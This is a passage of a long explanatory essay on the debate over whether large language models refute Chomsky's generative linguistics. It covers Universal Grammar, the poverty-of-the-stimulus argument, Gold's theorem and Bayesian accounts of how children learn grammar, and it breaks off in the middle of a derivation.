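# Do large language models challenge generative linguistics? The data gap, the airplane analogy and the nature of explanation

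## The dispute and the ideas behind it

Generative linguistics is the research tradition that Noam Chomsky began in the 1950s. Its members describe a speaker's knowledge of a language as a finite system of rules or principles that generates the language's sentences and their structures. Because a clause can contain another clause, the system covers an unlimited number of sentences. Large language models are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text, mainly to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). They produce fluent, grammatical prose without anyone writing a grammar into them. The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued from this in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), and linguists wrote the first rebuttals within the month.

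The dispute over statistics is as old as generative linguistics. In 1957 Chomsky compared *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* with the same words in reverse, *Furiously sleep ideas green colorless*. Neither makes sense, and he assumed that neither had ever occurred in English, so he concluded that any statistical model would have to treat both as equally remote from English. Yet English speakers hear only the first as a sentence. Futrell and Mahowald recount in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026) that linguists took such cases to mean that only formal rules over structured symbols could characterise a language. Linguists also expected to have to write those rules themselves, since learning them from data looked hard or impossible.

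### A grammar and the capacity to acquire one

The central question of generative linguistics is how a child comes to know a grammar. Most three-year-olds know fewer than a thousand words (Kodner, Payne and Heinz 2023, *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*), yet their sentences largely obey the rules of the language around them. Linguists use the term "primary linguistic data" for the language a child encounters while acquiring a grammar. Infinitely many grammars fit any such sample, but children still reliably arrive at ones with the same complex rules. Chomsky's explanation is that children are born with constraints, specific to language, on which grammars they consider (summarised in Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon 2026, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*). These constraints are called Universal Grammar, and the argument that children must have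 them because the data are too limited is called the poverty of the stimulus.

Universal Grammar, on Chomsky's hypothesis, is the inborn capacity to acquire a particular grammar, along with limits on which grammars can be acquired. It is not itself the grammar of any language. A child of English-speaking parents who grows up among Japanese speakers acquires Japanese, in which the verb follows its object, so the English order of verb and object cannot be inborn.

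Part of the evidence for such limits comes from comparing languages. Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, gives the example *How did you know the man who broke the window?* Nobody can answer this question with *with a hammer*, even if the man broke the window with one, and the same holds in every language in which linguists have tested it. Generative linguists take such patterns as evidence of Universal Grammar. Piantadosi doubts that they have found any regularities across languages that need this explanation, citing a 2009 survey by Nicholas Evans and Stephen Levinson. Katzir replies that the survey does not address this pattern or the others he lists.

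Piantadosi also uses the term Universal Grammar more narrowly than Kodner and colleagues do. He means specific principles that linguists have proposed, such as the binding principles, which govern what words like *herself* can refer to, and he stresses that nobody had to build them into a language model. Kodner and colleagues ask what the built-in biases of a successful learner could be "if not some form of the Universal Grammar". A network with helpful biases but no built-in grammatical principles therefore counts against Universal Grammar in the narrow sense and for it in the broad sense. Piantadosi likewise reserves *generative* for the mainstream Chomskyan theories, while Kodner and colleagues defend generative linguistics "broadly construed".

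Generative linguists also separate competence, what a speaker knows of the language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. Katzir's example is *The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died*. Most people can't follow it at first hearing, but given time they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse and the mouse died. Their grammar allows the sentence, but it overloads their working memory.

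Katzir holds that language models have no such division, so when a model misreads a sentence, the error lies in its knowledge. His example was GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, which could not work out who did what in a sentence of the same kind, even when he told it to think longer. He reported that its successor, GPT-4, generally parsed such sentences correctly. Since late 2024, developers have also released models that do better on hard problems when they can work through more intermediate steps, which weakens the contrast he drew.

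Futrell and Mahowald also object to the principle. They argue that the knowledge in a network's internal representations can be separated from how well a later component extracts it, which gives the network a competence and a performance of sorts. They add that nobody observes human competence directly either. Linguists infer it from performance, including people's judgments of which sentences sound right, and can draw the same kind of inference about a network.

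### Linear and hierarchical rules

A linear rule is a rule over word order, and a hierarchical rule is a rule over phrases nested within phrases. English yes-or-no questions show the difference. To turn *The accordion is out in the rain* into a question, a speaker puts *is* at the front: *Is the accordion out in the rain?* Two rules describe this equally well:

- Linear: move the first *is* in the sentence to the front.
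- Hierarchical: move the *is* of the main clause to the front.

With a single *is* in the sentence, the rules cannot come apart. They do in an example that Piantadosi uses, *The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain*. The words *that is being repaired* form a clause inside the subject, so the structure is

[The accordion [that is being repaired]] is out in the rain.

The first *is* from the left belongs to the inner clause. Fronting it gives *Is the accordion that being repaired is out in the rain?*, which no English speaker would accept. The hierarchical rule treats the whole subject as one unit, however long it is, and fronts the *is* that comes after it. The result is the correct question, *Is the accordion that is being repaired out in the rain?*

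The linear rule is simpler to apply because it requires only reading from the left until the first *is*, whereas the hierarchical rule requires knowing where the subject ends. Subject-verb agreement also depends on hierarchy. In *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, the verb agrees with *keys*, the head of the subject, and not with the nearer noun *cabinet*. Kodner and colleagues add that linguists would be surprised to discover a language whose verbs agreed with whichever noun came third. In a talk that Milway quotes in *A Response to Piantadosi (2023)*, Chomsky claims more generally that the core rules of language ignore the linear order of words altogether.

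In early 2023, Piantadosi gave ChatGPT the accordion sentence and asked for the corresponding question, and it answered correctly. A single correct answer does not show what rule, if any, ChatGPT used. Piantadosi also doubts that the puzzle is well posed. Asking which *is* a child moves assumes that speakers derive questions from statements, which a system that learns only by predicting text need not do. The learner's problem remains, though, because however speakers form questions, they accept one of the two accordion questions and reject the other, and hearing *Is the accordion out in the rain?* would not tell a child which one to accept.

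### How a language model is trained

A language model's architecture is the design that fixes how many adjustable numbers, called parameters, the network contains and how they combine to turn a stretch of text into a prediction. Before training, the parameters' values are more or less arbitrary, so the predictions are useless.

Training repeats one short cycle a vast number of times. The network takes in some text, say *The accordion that the boys dropped*, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares this with the token that does come next. Suppose it is *is*, and the network gave *is* a probability of 1/64. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, here −log₂(1/64), or 6 bits. A probability of 1/2 would have cost only 1 bit. Calculus then supplies, for each parameter, the direction in which a small change would lower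 the penalty, and the program adjusts all the parameters slightly at once. Over a whole text of tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, training pushes down the total

−Σ log₂ p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁),

where p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) is the probability the network gave to token number *t* after seeing all the tokens before it. The lowest total belongs to the parameters that make the text most probable. They are also, as Piantadosi notes, the parameters that allow the shortest description of the text.

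Nobody labels the nouns or the clauses in this procedure. The next word is the only correction the network receives, but it can carry grammatical information. In the example, a network that relied on the nearest noun, *boys*, would predict *are* and be corrected, while one that tracked the subject, *accordion*, would predict *is*. Modern architectures contain a mechanism called attention, which lets a word far back in the text influence the prediction. Piantadosi thinks this is probably the main difference between them and the most popular earlier models.

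Some models used in grammar research follow a variant of this scheme. Bazin and colleagues distinguish causal models such as GPT, which predict each token from the earlier ones, from masked models such as BERT, which fill in a hidden token using the words on both sides. Developers of chat products adjust the parameters again in a further stage, using people's feedback on the answers.

The term "language model" is used for three different things: the architecture, the training data and the trained model, which is the architecture with the parameter values it has after training. In a rough parallel with a child learning language, the architecture corresponds to the inborn capacity for language, the training data to the primary linguistic data, and the trained model to the grammar the child has as an adult.

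The disputants often differ in whether they mean the architecture, the trained model or the training data. Chomsky once compared language models to a physics theory consisting of the two words "Anything goes". He was objecting to the range of things the architecture can learn, which in his view includes languages no human could acquire. Piantadosi replied that a trained model is no longer "anything goes", because it carries out one specific computation. He added that architectures differ in what they learn easily even when they are equally powerful in principle. For example, a three-layer network can approximate any computable function, but it does not work well at this kind of text prediction. Piantadosi's claim that learning succeeds with few constraints is about the architecture, but when he calls language models theories of language, he chiefly means what their parameters encode after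 training. Kodner and colleagues object to the amount of text in the training data.

Evidence from commercial chatbots also poses a practical problem. Milway observed that ChatGPT had moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 since its release and that both models were closed. Outsiders could put questions to the models but could not inspect their design or training data.

### The course of the exchange

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a neural network that learned to form English past tenses, and in 1988 Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied that the network did not generalise as children do. The past-tense debate, over whether such networks could replace the rules of linguistic theory, continued into the 1990s.

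The current round of the dispute began on 8 March 2023, when the *New York Times* published *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a guest essay by two linguists and the director of artificial intelligence at the technology company Oceanit (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023). They acknowledged that ChatGPT and its rivals were "marvels of machine learning" (quoted in Fortune, 2023), but denied any likeness to the human mind and called ChatGPT "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching" (quoted in Oceanit, 2023).

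Piantadosi posted his paper the same month on LingBuzz, an open archive for linguistics, and had put up four versions by the end of March. That summer he added a postscript answering his critics, and the paper became a chapter in a 2024 volume in honour of the linguist Dan Everett.

Katzir dated the first version of his reply 17 March 2023, and the journal *Biolinguistics* published it that December. He argued that language models fail to learn constraints that every English-speaking child masters, even when trained on far more language than a child encounters. Jon Rawski and Lucie Baumont answered with a single page, "Modern language models refute nothing", which Fulton (2023) was already discussing on 23 March in *Language Models, Theory, and Tools*. They objected to the logic, because a model that behaves as people do need not work as people do. Milway argued that nobody can refute an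 approach, since approaches are neither true nor false. He added that generative theories are about human cognition, and he thought language models were poor models of it.

The longest of these replies came in August 2023 from Kodner, Payne and Heinz, who made four points:

1. Children become fluent after exposure to several orders of magnitude less language than the models train on, and the models show little promise of explaining how.
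2. Language models bear on the mental structures behind human language as airplanes bear on how birds fly.
3. Language models cannot be scientific theories of language, above all because a theory must offer explanations that people can interpret as well as predictions.
4. Finding out whether a model's abilities rival a human's requires a separate theory of what the human abilities are, and generative linguistics provides one.

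Some later contributions took sides less firmly. Chesi (2025), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, wrote that Piantadosi's dismissal of Chomsky was "ruthless, but generative linguists deserve it", and found partial support for the critique. Futrell and Mahowald sought a middle position, arguing that language models do not replace linguistic theory but are highly informative about how people might learn and represent language. They posted their article in January 2025, and *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints major articles together with responses from other scholars, published it online that July and in its 2026 volume.

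In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to the commentators dated 1 April 2026, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reject what they call the String Statistics Strawman, the inference that a system that learns from strings of words can represent only strings of words. They also report that people had read them very differently. Raphaël Millière saw "a compelling middle path", while Rawski and Heinz, the latter a co-author of the August 2023 reply, wrote that the pair's "centrism is an illusion". Futrell and Mahowald insist that their centrism is sincere and that linguistic theory still holds the best available account of what speakers know.

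## What language models are said to refute

Piantadosi's case goes well beyond the question of inborn grammar. He also rejects the way linguists in Chomsky's tradition describe sentences, their view of probability and their way of doing science. The same argument supports all of this:

1. Modern language models have acquired the grammar of the languages they write.
2. Nobody built into them the principles that generative linguists called necessary.
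3. The models are precise, implemented theories of language that researchers have tested, while generative theories have largely avoided such tests.
4. So the models refute Chomsky's approach to language.

Fluent output alone cannot establish the first premise, because a model might produce the right sentences by exploiting regularities that merely coincide with the grammar. Besides ChatGPT's answers, Piantadosi cites SyntaxGym, a collection of standard tests on which a variant of OpenAI's GPT-2 scored nearly 90%. Deciding whether the premise is true requires tests that a model can't pass by using shortcuts, and experiments on what the network computes internally.

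The second premise is partly about how the models are built and partly about what linguists have claimed. An engineer can confirm that a network's design contains no binding principles, no rule that phrases always split in two and no island constraints (limits on which parts of a sentence one can ask about, as in the example of the broken window). It is harder to establish what linguists thought these principles were necessary for. Piantadosi recalls that his undergraduate syntax textbook offered a "proof" that nobody can learn an infinite, productive system and that parts of syntax must therefore be innate. If the first premise holds, one working language model is enough to refute that claim. Kodner and colleagues defend a narrower claim about children with limited experience, and testing it requires models trained on about as much language as a child hears.

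Whether the third premise is true depends largely on what one expects a theory to do, but part of it can be tested. A linguist could write out a generative grammar, run it on SyntaxGym and compare the scores. Piantadosi complained that nobody seemed to have done so.

Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion still depends on an inference from networks to people. Rawski and Baumont called that inference a fallacy, and Piantadosi replied that he had meant the argument to be inductive.

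### Milway's objection and five separate targets

Milway objected that nobody can refute an approach, although one can show that it is ineffective or counterproductive. He therefore suggested two ways to repair the thesis: language models refute Chomsky's theories, or they make his approach obsolete.

He rejected both. Against the first, he wrote that no generative linguist he knew of had denied that statistical models could do what ChatGPT does, and that Chomsky had often said such models would predict better than any scientific theory, given enough data and computing power. Against the second, he wrote that Piantadosi had not explained how ChatGPT forms its questions, and that such explanations are the core of Chomsky's approach.

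Piantadosi answered that people speak of the refutation of behaviourism all the time, and often credit Chomsky with it. By refuting an approach he means showing that its core assumptions "probably don't work", so that it is unlikely to be productive. This is a fair answer, but it weakens the claim in his title, and it requires him to name the core assumptions and argue successfully against them. His chapter contains at least five, and each can be right or wrong independently of the others.

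| Target | Case against it | What would have to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Grammar | Models learn grammar without inborn grammatical principles | Premises 1 and 2, for a learner with a child's experience |
| Minimalism | Models have no single core operation and memorise a great deal | Premises 1 and 3, and trained models contain nothing like the structures Minimalism proposes |
| Autonomy of syntax | Models store syntax and meaning in the same vectors | Premise 1, and no separation between the two develops in training |
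| Dismissal of probability | Predicting words is enough to learn grammar from | Premise 1 |
| Chomsky's method | Building and testing models has beaten informal reasoning from principles | Premise 3, and prediction is a fair measure of a theory |

Minimalism, the research programme that Chomsky set out in the 1990s, is an attempt to derive syntax from very little machinery, above all merge, an operation that joins two elements into one unordered unit. Kodner and colleagues stress that the poverty of the stimulus does not depend on Minimalism or any other framework, so a linguist could give up Minimalism and keep Universal Grammar.

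Piantadosi objects that nothing in a language model corresponds to merge. The models succeed through billions of parameters, a large store of memorised expressions, and attention, which can link words that have no structural relation. He also asks by what measure merge is simpler than other elementary systems that can also be used to build hierarchical structure, such as cellular automata (grids of cells that update by fixed rules).

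But a network designed without merge may still develop something like it in training. Piantadosi grants that a model which handles words like *herself* correctly may contain computations similar to the binding principles, though he thinks it very unlikely that they take the form generative syntax predicts. McCoy's commentary *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026) takes the possibility more seriously, and Futrell and Mahowald agree that models could turn out to embody formal structures of the generative kind, which they would count as "a striking victory for generativism". Until someone demonstrates this, they give more credit to the distributional tradition, which studies words through the contexts they occur in. They think a researcher from that tradition in the 1980s could feel vindicated by today's models, and they doubt that a generative linguist could.

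### Form without meaning

The autonomy of syntax is the thesis that sentence structure does not reduce to meaning or to statistics about words. The standard illustration is *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*. Every neighbouring pair of words clashes (nothing is both colorless and green, for example, and ideas do not sleep), yet the sentence has the same structure as *Fluffy orange cats sleep peacefully*. Chomsky concluded in 1957 that grammar is "autonomous and independent of meaning" (quoted in Piantadosi).

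In early 2023 Piantadosi asked ChatGPT why the sentence was interesting and got a competent explanation, which he assumed was mostly regurgitated. He then asked for ten more like it, which included *Purple fluffy clouds dream wildly*, *Blue glittery unicorns jump excitedly* and *Black shiny kangaroos hop playfully*. He conceded that these were not wholly meaningless and suggested that meaningless language is rare in the training data.

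Kodner and colleagues replied that Piantadosi had confused rare combinations of words with infelicitous ones, which make no sense. A unicorn, for example, can be both blue and glittery. They said that only *clouds dream* came close to nonsense, and that even this phrase returned more than a hundred thousand hits on Google. All ten sentences also followed one template, with a colour word first and usually something shiny or fluffy second. In their view, ChatGPT could state the lesson of Chomsky's sentence but could not apply it. Milway pointed out that people rarely hear meaningless sentences either, but can still make them up.

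In his postscript, Piantadosi defended his position. ChatGPT had kept the syntactic form while changing the words, which he took as evidence that it knew some syntax and could separate it from meaning. He also complained that his critics had never asked whether people would do better with the same prompt.

Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, reports an informal test of that kind. He asked people and GPT-5 for grammatical sentences that were as meaningless as possible, and the participants then rated GPT-5's sentences as meaningless as the people's. He prints two examples, *Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins* and *Burpy trees monkey in mountain poodle*, one written by a person and the other by GPT-5. The prompt was more explicit than Piantadosi's, but the test answers the objection that language models cannot produce real nonsense.

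Lupyan also found that base models, which are trained only to predict text, struggle with the task. They will write *A cat barks at the dog*, which is merely implausible. The ability to separate meaning from grammar on request seems to appear after a little further training on instructions and answers, even when that material contains no judgments of grammaticality. Prediction alone therefore did not produce the behaviour Piantadosi claimed for it, at least not in a form the models could display.

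None of this counts against autonomy if the thesis is only that a sentence can be well formed without making sense. A model that writes grammatical nonsense illustrates that thesis. Piantadosi objects to a stronger version, on which a separate mechanism handles syntax. A language model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and its designers don't reserve some of the numbers for grammar and others for meaning. He concludes that a system can generalise syntactically without treating syntax separately.

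Training can create divisions that a model's design lacks. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) compared sentences that have the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, and found an "imperfect but clear separation" between syntax and meaning inside models that had no linguistic assumptions built in. Removing the syntactic component also disturbed the measures of meaning, so the two remain entangled to some degree. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that methods for reading syntax out of a network may be picking up statistical cues instead of abstract structure.

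Brain research gives more direct evidence about people, and it supports Piantadosi's view. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, summarise imaging studies in which the brain's language regions respond to both syntax and word meaning, with no separate region for either. They note that other researchers criticise these studies for relying on one imaging method.

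### Probability and grammaticality

Chomsky's position on probability was blunt. In 1969 he called the notion of the probability of a sentence "an entirely useless one" (quoted in Piantadosi). The 1957 argument behind it works against the simplest statistical models. Suppose a model estimates how likely *ideas* is after *green* by counting:

p(ideas | green) = count(green ideas) / count(green).

If the pair never occurs in the text, the estimate is zero, and Chomsky's sentence gets the same probability as its reversal. A model can escape this by sorting words into classes *c* that it infers from the text:

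p(ideas | green) = Σ p(c | green) · p(ideas | c), summed over the classes.

Now the estimate is positive, because *green* often precedes words of the same class as *ideas*. Nouns seldom precede adjectives in English, so *ideas green* scores much lower. Piantadosi cites Fernando Pereira's work of 2000, among others, as showing that statistical models can tell the two strings apart. *Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) describes how neural networks extend the idea. A model that counts sequences treats *Anna likes cats* and *Lily loves dogs* as unrelated, but one that learns vectors places words with similar contexts near each other, so it can generalise from one sentence to the other.

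The success of the models, then, is enough to show that Chomsky was wrong about the usefulness of probability for learning. But it does not show that a grammatical sentence is simply a probable one. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) derives predictions from the assumption that a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar, and tests them on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. Within a minimal pair, where the two sentences mean nearly the same thing, the models' probabilities correspond to human judgments. Across unrelated sentences, probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical ones poorly, because a grammatical sentence about something odd can be less probable than an ungrammatical one about something ordinary.

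*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trains probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal states, to predict whether a sentence is grammatical. The probes did better than the model's own sentence probabilities, and their scores correlated only moderately with those probabilities. Networks trained to predict text thus seem to develop something like Chomsky's distinction between grammatical and probable sentences.

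Borchmann would resist this conclusion. He follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who held that frequency of use governs language and that a rule is just a high-frequency pattern. Chomsky's sentence is compatible with this view, since its pattern of two adjectives, a noun, a verb and an adverb is common even though its combination of words is not. But counting that pattern requires first classifying words as adjectives and nouns, and those classes are part of what a theory of grammar is supposed to supply.

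### Language and thought

Piantadosi also argues that the models count against Chomsky's view that language is a system for expressing thought, used mainly for speaking to oneself. He relies on a review by Kyle Mahowald and colleagues, who found that language models had mastered much of grammar but still failed at reasoning. He infers that syntax can exist, and can probably be acquired, separately from robust thinking.

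Models now reason far better than those of early 2023, and good grammar combined with poor logic no longer describes the best of them. Hanna and colleagues have since looked for a division between language and other abilities inside five models. They searched for circuits, the small parts of a network that suffice for a given task, and compared circuits for grammar and word meaning with circuits for tasks such as reasoning and recalling facts. The two groups overlapped little, but the grammar circuits also overlapped little with one another, so the study found no single language module. However, a circuit for one grammatical task could perform other grammatical tasks better than reasoning tasks.

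Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found a much clearer division. They tested six models on 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and reasoning about the physical world. The models could handle all four, with average accuracy ranging from 81% in physical reasoning to 85% in language. For each task, they identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most. Tasks within an area shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different areas.

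They then disrupted the neurons for one task, by substituting the activity that a different input would have caused, and measured the effect on other tasks. Disrupting language neurons lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in the other areas by less than 0.5%. The models could still reason but made grammatical mistakes.

In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) tested in five smaller models whether the division only reflects the different vocabulary of sums and sentences. A sum written in words used much the same circuit as one written in numerals, while merely spelling out an expression used a different circuit from calculating it. They also compared working out the grouping in *6 + 2 \* 5* with doing so in a short sentence, because linguists have long noted that both involve phrases nested within phrases.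 These two tasks used separate circuits.

So the dissociation still holds, on better evidence than Piantadosi had. The claim that language can be *acquired* separately from thought has weaker support, since these networks learned to reason largely from text. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, argue that one ability can depend on another even if the two use separate circuits. A model may use different mechanisms for verb agreement and for diagnosing a patient, yet be unable to make the diagnosis if it had never learned language. They suggest that the same is true of people, who acquire ready-made concepts, such as exact numbers, along with the words for them.

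The human evidence is also contested. Piantadosi cites a review in which Evelina Fedorenko and Rosemary Varley report that patients with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can often still do logic and mathematics. Lupyan and colleagues cite aphasic patients with impaired nonverbal reasoning, and deaf children who grew up without a sign language and struggle to infer what others believe.

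Chomsky and his followers have long held that syntax is distinct from the rest of cognition. The findings on neurons fit this view better than they fit the uniform system Piantadosi describes, because the network developed its own neurons for language without being designed to. But Han and colleagues did not separate syntax from word meaning, so their result does not support the autonomy of syntax within language.

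### Chomsky's method and what survives it

Chomsky looks for underlying principles in idealised cases and does not try to fit large amounts of data, a method he calls Galilean. In a 2012 interview he imagined replacing the physics department with computers that analyse endless videotapes of what happens outside the window. He said they would predict the next event better than the physicists but provide none of the understanding that science aims at (quoted in Piantadosi). The remark supports Milway's point that Chomsky did not expect to win a contest of prediction, at least by 2012.

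Piantadosi replies that language is emergent, like a stock market or a beehive. In such systems, simple individual behaviour produces results that nobody can foresee by thinking about the rules, so researchers have to simulate the system and compare the simulation with the real one. He holds that generative linguists instead reasoned informally from principles that they never tested against very different starting points, including neural networks. Borchmann cites a similar complaint from Mańczak, who held that an analysis is valid only if one can rebuild the thing analysed from its parts, and who observed that generative linguists had not produced a complete grammar of any actual language.

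The performance of the models bears less directly on this target than on the other four. If the aim is understanding, better prediction by a model does not show that the method failed. The criticism that linguists neglected to implement and compare their theories is separate and would have force even if language models had never worked.

Piantadosi accepts much of Chomsky's approach. He expects its insistence that cognitive structures are real to last, along with its focus on children as creators of language whose biases shape what they learn. He thinks Chomsky was probably right that many languages are hierarchical. He credits linguists in the tradition with documenting less widely spoken languages and with discovering puzzles such as islands, which he says remain "targets to be explained" whatever happens to the theories about them. But he suggests that the tradition's most permanent legacy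 may be a warning about what happens when the study of language is isolated from the rest of science.

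## Whether children could learn grammar from what they hear

On the poverty of the stimulus, Piantadosi writes that large language models "essentially lay this issue to rest". He argues that they capture almost all the key phenomena of grammar without the constraints that generative linguists called necessary. Kodner and colleagues reply that the mathematics of learning "clearly and firmly" supports the poverty of the stimulus argument. Both sides can cite theorems, and they disagree partly because some versions of the argument are much stronger than others.

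### Three versions of the argument

With the accordion question as the example, the argument runs:

1. Children acquire a grammar in which the rule for questions is hierarchical.
2. The primary linguistic data also fit other grammars, such as one with the linear rule.
3. Children nevertheless reliably arrive at the hierarchical rule.
4. A learner with no preference among the grammars that fit its data would not do this.
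5. So children have a preference that does not come from the data.

Learning theorists call such a preference an inductive bias. It is whatever makes a learner choose one generalisation over others that fit the same data. A learner's hypothesis space is the set of grammars it can arrive at.

Step 2 is a factual claim about what children hear, and Piantadosi cites Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz among those who have challenged it. Most of the theoretical dispute concerns how much follows in step 5. The bias could be

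- any bias at all, however weak;
- a strong bias, which leaves only a small part of the conceivable grammars in serious contention; or
- an inborn bias specific to language, which is Universal Grammar as Chomsky describes it.

A counting argument proves that learners need some bias. Suppose there are only 100 possible sentences, a language can be any set of them, and a child has heard 20. Those 20 sentences are consistent with 2⁸⁰ languages, because each of the other 80 can be included or left out. Any sentence the child has not heard is in exactly half of these languages, so a child with no preference among them has no basis for judging whether it belongs to the language.

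The same counting applies to learning anything from examples. Chater (2004), in *What can be learned from positive data?*, objected on these grounds to the idea that language poses a special logical problem. If it did, all learning from experience would face the same problem. He joked that explaining scientists' recent advances would then require an inborn "Cosmology Acquisition Device", alongside the Language Acquisition Device that linguists attribute to children.

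Piantadosi accepts that learners need some bias, since he grants that a network's design makes some patterns easier to learn than others. But he denies that they need a strong one, or any inborn constraints on grammar. Kodner and colleagues begin from the counting problem, which they call "the basic problem of making generalizations from experience". Their theorems concern learners with limited time and data, and so support the conclusion that the bias must be strong. They then identify this bias with Universal Grammar. Futrell and Mahowald allow that children's biases may well be innate and specific to language, but they deny that learning a language requires this.

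### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold gave the question a mathematical form in his 1967 paper *Language Identification in the Limit*. He treated a language as a set of sentences. A speaker picks one language from a class of possible languages and utters its sentences in any order, with any repetitions, as long as every sentence eventually appears. After each utterance, the learner guesses which language it is hearing. It succeeds if its guesses eventually settle permanently on the right one. The learner has unlimited time but hears only positive examples, meaning that nobody tells it which sentences do not belong to the language.

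Gold proved that no learner can succeed on a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. To see why, let the sentences be strings of the letter *a*. The class contains every finite set of such strings and the infinite language A, which contains all of them (*a*, *aa*, *aaa* and so on). Suppose some learner succeeds on every language in this class.

1. The speaker keeps repeating *a*. This is a proper presentation of the language {*a*}, so the learner must sooner or later guess {*a*}.
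2. The speaker then switches to *aa* and keeps repeating that. The whole sequence is now a proper presentation of {*a*, *aa*}, so the learner must sooner or later guess {*a*, *aa*}.
3. The speaker switches to *aaa*, waits for the learner to guess {*a*, *aa*, *aaa*}, and carries on in this way without end.

The speaker eventually utters every string in A, so the endless sequence is a proper presentation of A. But the learner keeps changing its guess and never settles on A, which contradicts the assumption that it succeeds on every language in the class.

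Guessing A early would not help, because if the speaker went on repeating *a* forever, nothing the learner heard would show that A was too large. With corrections, the learner could succeed on the whole class by guessing A until someone told it that a certain string was not in the language, and from then on guessing exactly the set of strings it had heard.

The theorem matters to linguists because the usual families of grammars, such as context-free grammars, generate every finite language and many infinite ones. Context-free grammars are the simplest standard kind that can nest phrases within phrases. Johnson (2004) reports that many people inferred that if children get no negative information, some other mechanism must keep them from settling on too large a language. They took the most plausible mechanism to be an innate cognitive ability specific to language. Johnson adds that views differ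 about what exactly the theorem shows.

Gold's theorem alone does not support that much. It requires the learner's hypothesis space to lack a certain property, and very large spaces can meet that requirement. Any finite class does, because the learner can always guess a language that contains everything it has heard and has no smaller such language inside it. One generative theory describes acquisition as setting a few categorical switches, and 30 two-way switches would give about a billion grammars. The theorem is no obstacle to learning from that list, but the same is true of any arbitrary list of a billion grammars, whether or not the restriction on the list has anything to do with language.

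### Evidence from what children never hear

Unlike the speaker in the proof, parents do not wait for each wrong guess before saying something new. If sentences occur with steady frequencies, the absence of some kind of sentence is evidence that the grammar does not allow it.

Suppose a child is deciding between two grammars. The narrow one allows 10 types of sentence, all equally likely. The wide one allows the same 10 and 10 more, again all equally likely. The child hears ten sentences, and all of them fit the narrow grammar. Under the narrow grammar each had a probability of 1/10, and under the wide grammar 1/20, so each sentence favours the narrow grammar by 2 to 1. Together they favour it by

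(1/10)¹⁰ ÷ (1/20)¹⁰ = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1.

Nobody has corrected the child or mentioned the other ten types. The child never heard them, although they should have made up half of what the child heard if the wide grammar were correct.

The example assumes that the child starts with no preference between the two grammars. A child who at first thought the wide grammar 1,000 times more likely would be almost evenly split between them after ten sentences, and after twenty would favor the narrow one by about 1,000 to 1. The example also assumes that the sentences are independent samples and that the child treats them as such. If the child assumed only that the grammar permits these sentences, and had no expectations about their frequency, the odds would not change and Gold's problem would return. Finally, the example assumes that parents make no speech errors. A single mistaken sentence from the other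 ten types would reduce the probability of the narrow grammar to zero, so a realistic learner has to allow for mistakes.

The result depends most on the assumption of equal frequencies. Suppose the extra types make up only 1% of speech under the wide grammar. Ten sentences that fit both grammars then favour the narrow one by only 1.1 to 1, and the child needs about 690 of them to reach 1,024 to 1. If the extra types occur once in a million sentences, the child needs nearly seven million. Arguments from the poverty of the stimulus often concern rare sentences, such as questions with a clause inside the subject, and not hearing a rare type is weak evidence that the grammar excludes it.

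The calculation can also be expressed in description lengths. The narrow grammar needs one bit fewer per sentence than the wide one because it chooses among half as many types. If the restriction that makes it narrow takes 30 extra bits to write down, the shorter sentence descriptions make up for them after 30 sentences. Under the simplicity principle, a learner should prefer the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) describes how researchers can use this principle to assess whether a linguistic pattern is learnable, and Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2011) examine the hypothesis that children acquire language by probabilistic inference.

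The example gives the child only two grammars to choose from. Piantadosi cites Amy Perfors and colleagues (2011), who ran a similar comparison on speech addressed to children, and it selected a hierarchical grammar over the alternatives. The study shows that such speech contains indirect evidence for hierarchy. But it also started from a list of candidate grammars, which leaves open how a child would get them.

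### An ideal learner

*'Ideal learning' of natural language* (Chater and Vitányi, 2007) showed that an idealised learner can learn any computable language from positive examples. The learner considers every computable process that might be producing the sentences it hears. It starts by giving each process a weight that halves with every additional bit in the shortest program for that process. It then predicts by taking a weighted average over all the processes, and those that predict badly lose weight.

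A short calculation shows why this works. Let μ(x) be the probability that the true process gives to a text x, let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for that process, and let M(x) be the probability from the learner's weighted average. Since the true process is one of the terms in the average, with a weight of at least 2⁻ᴷ,

M(x) ≥ 2⁻ᴷ · μ(x), and so −log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K.

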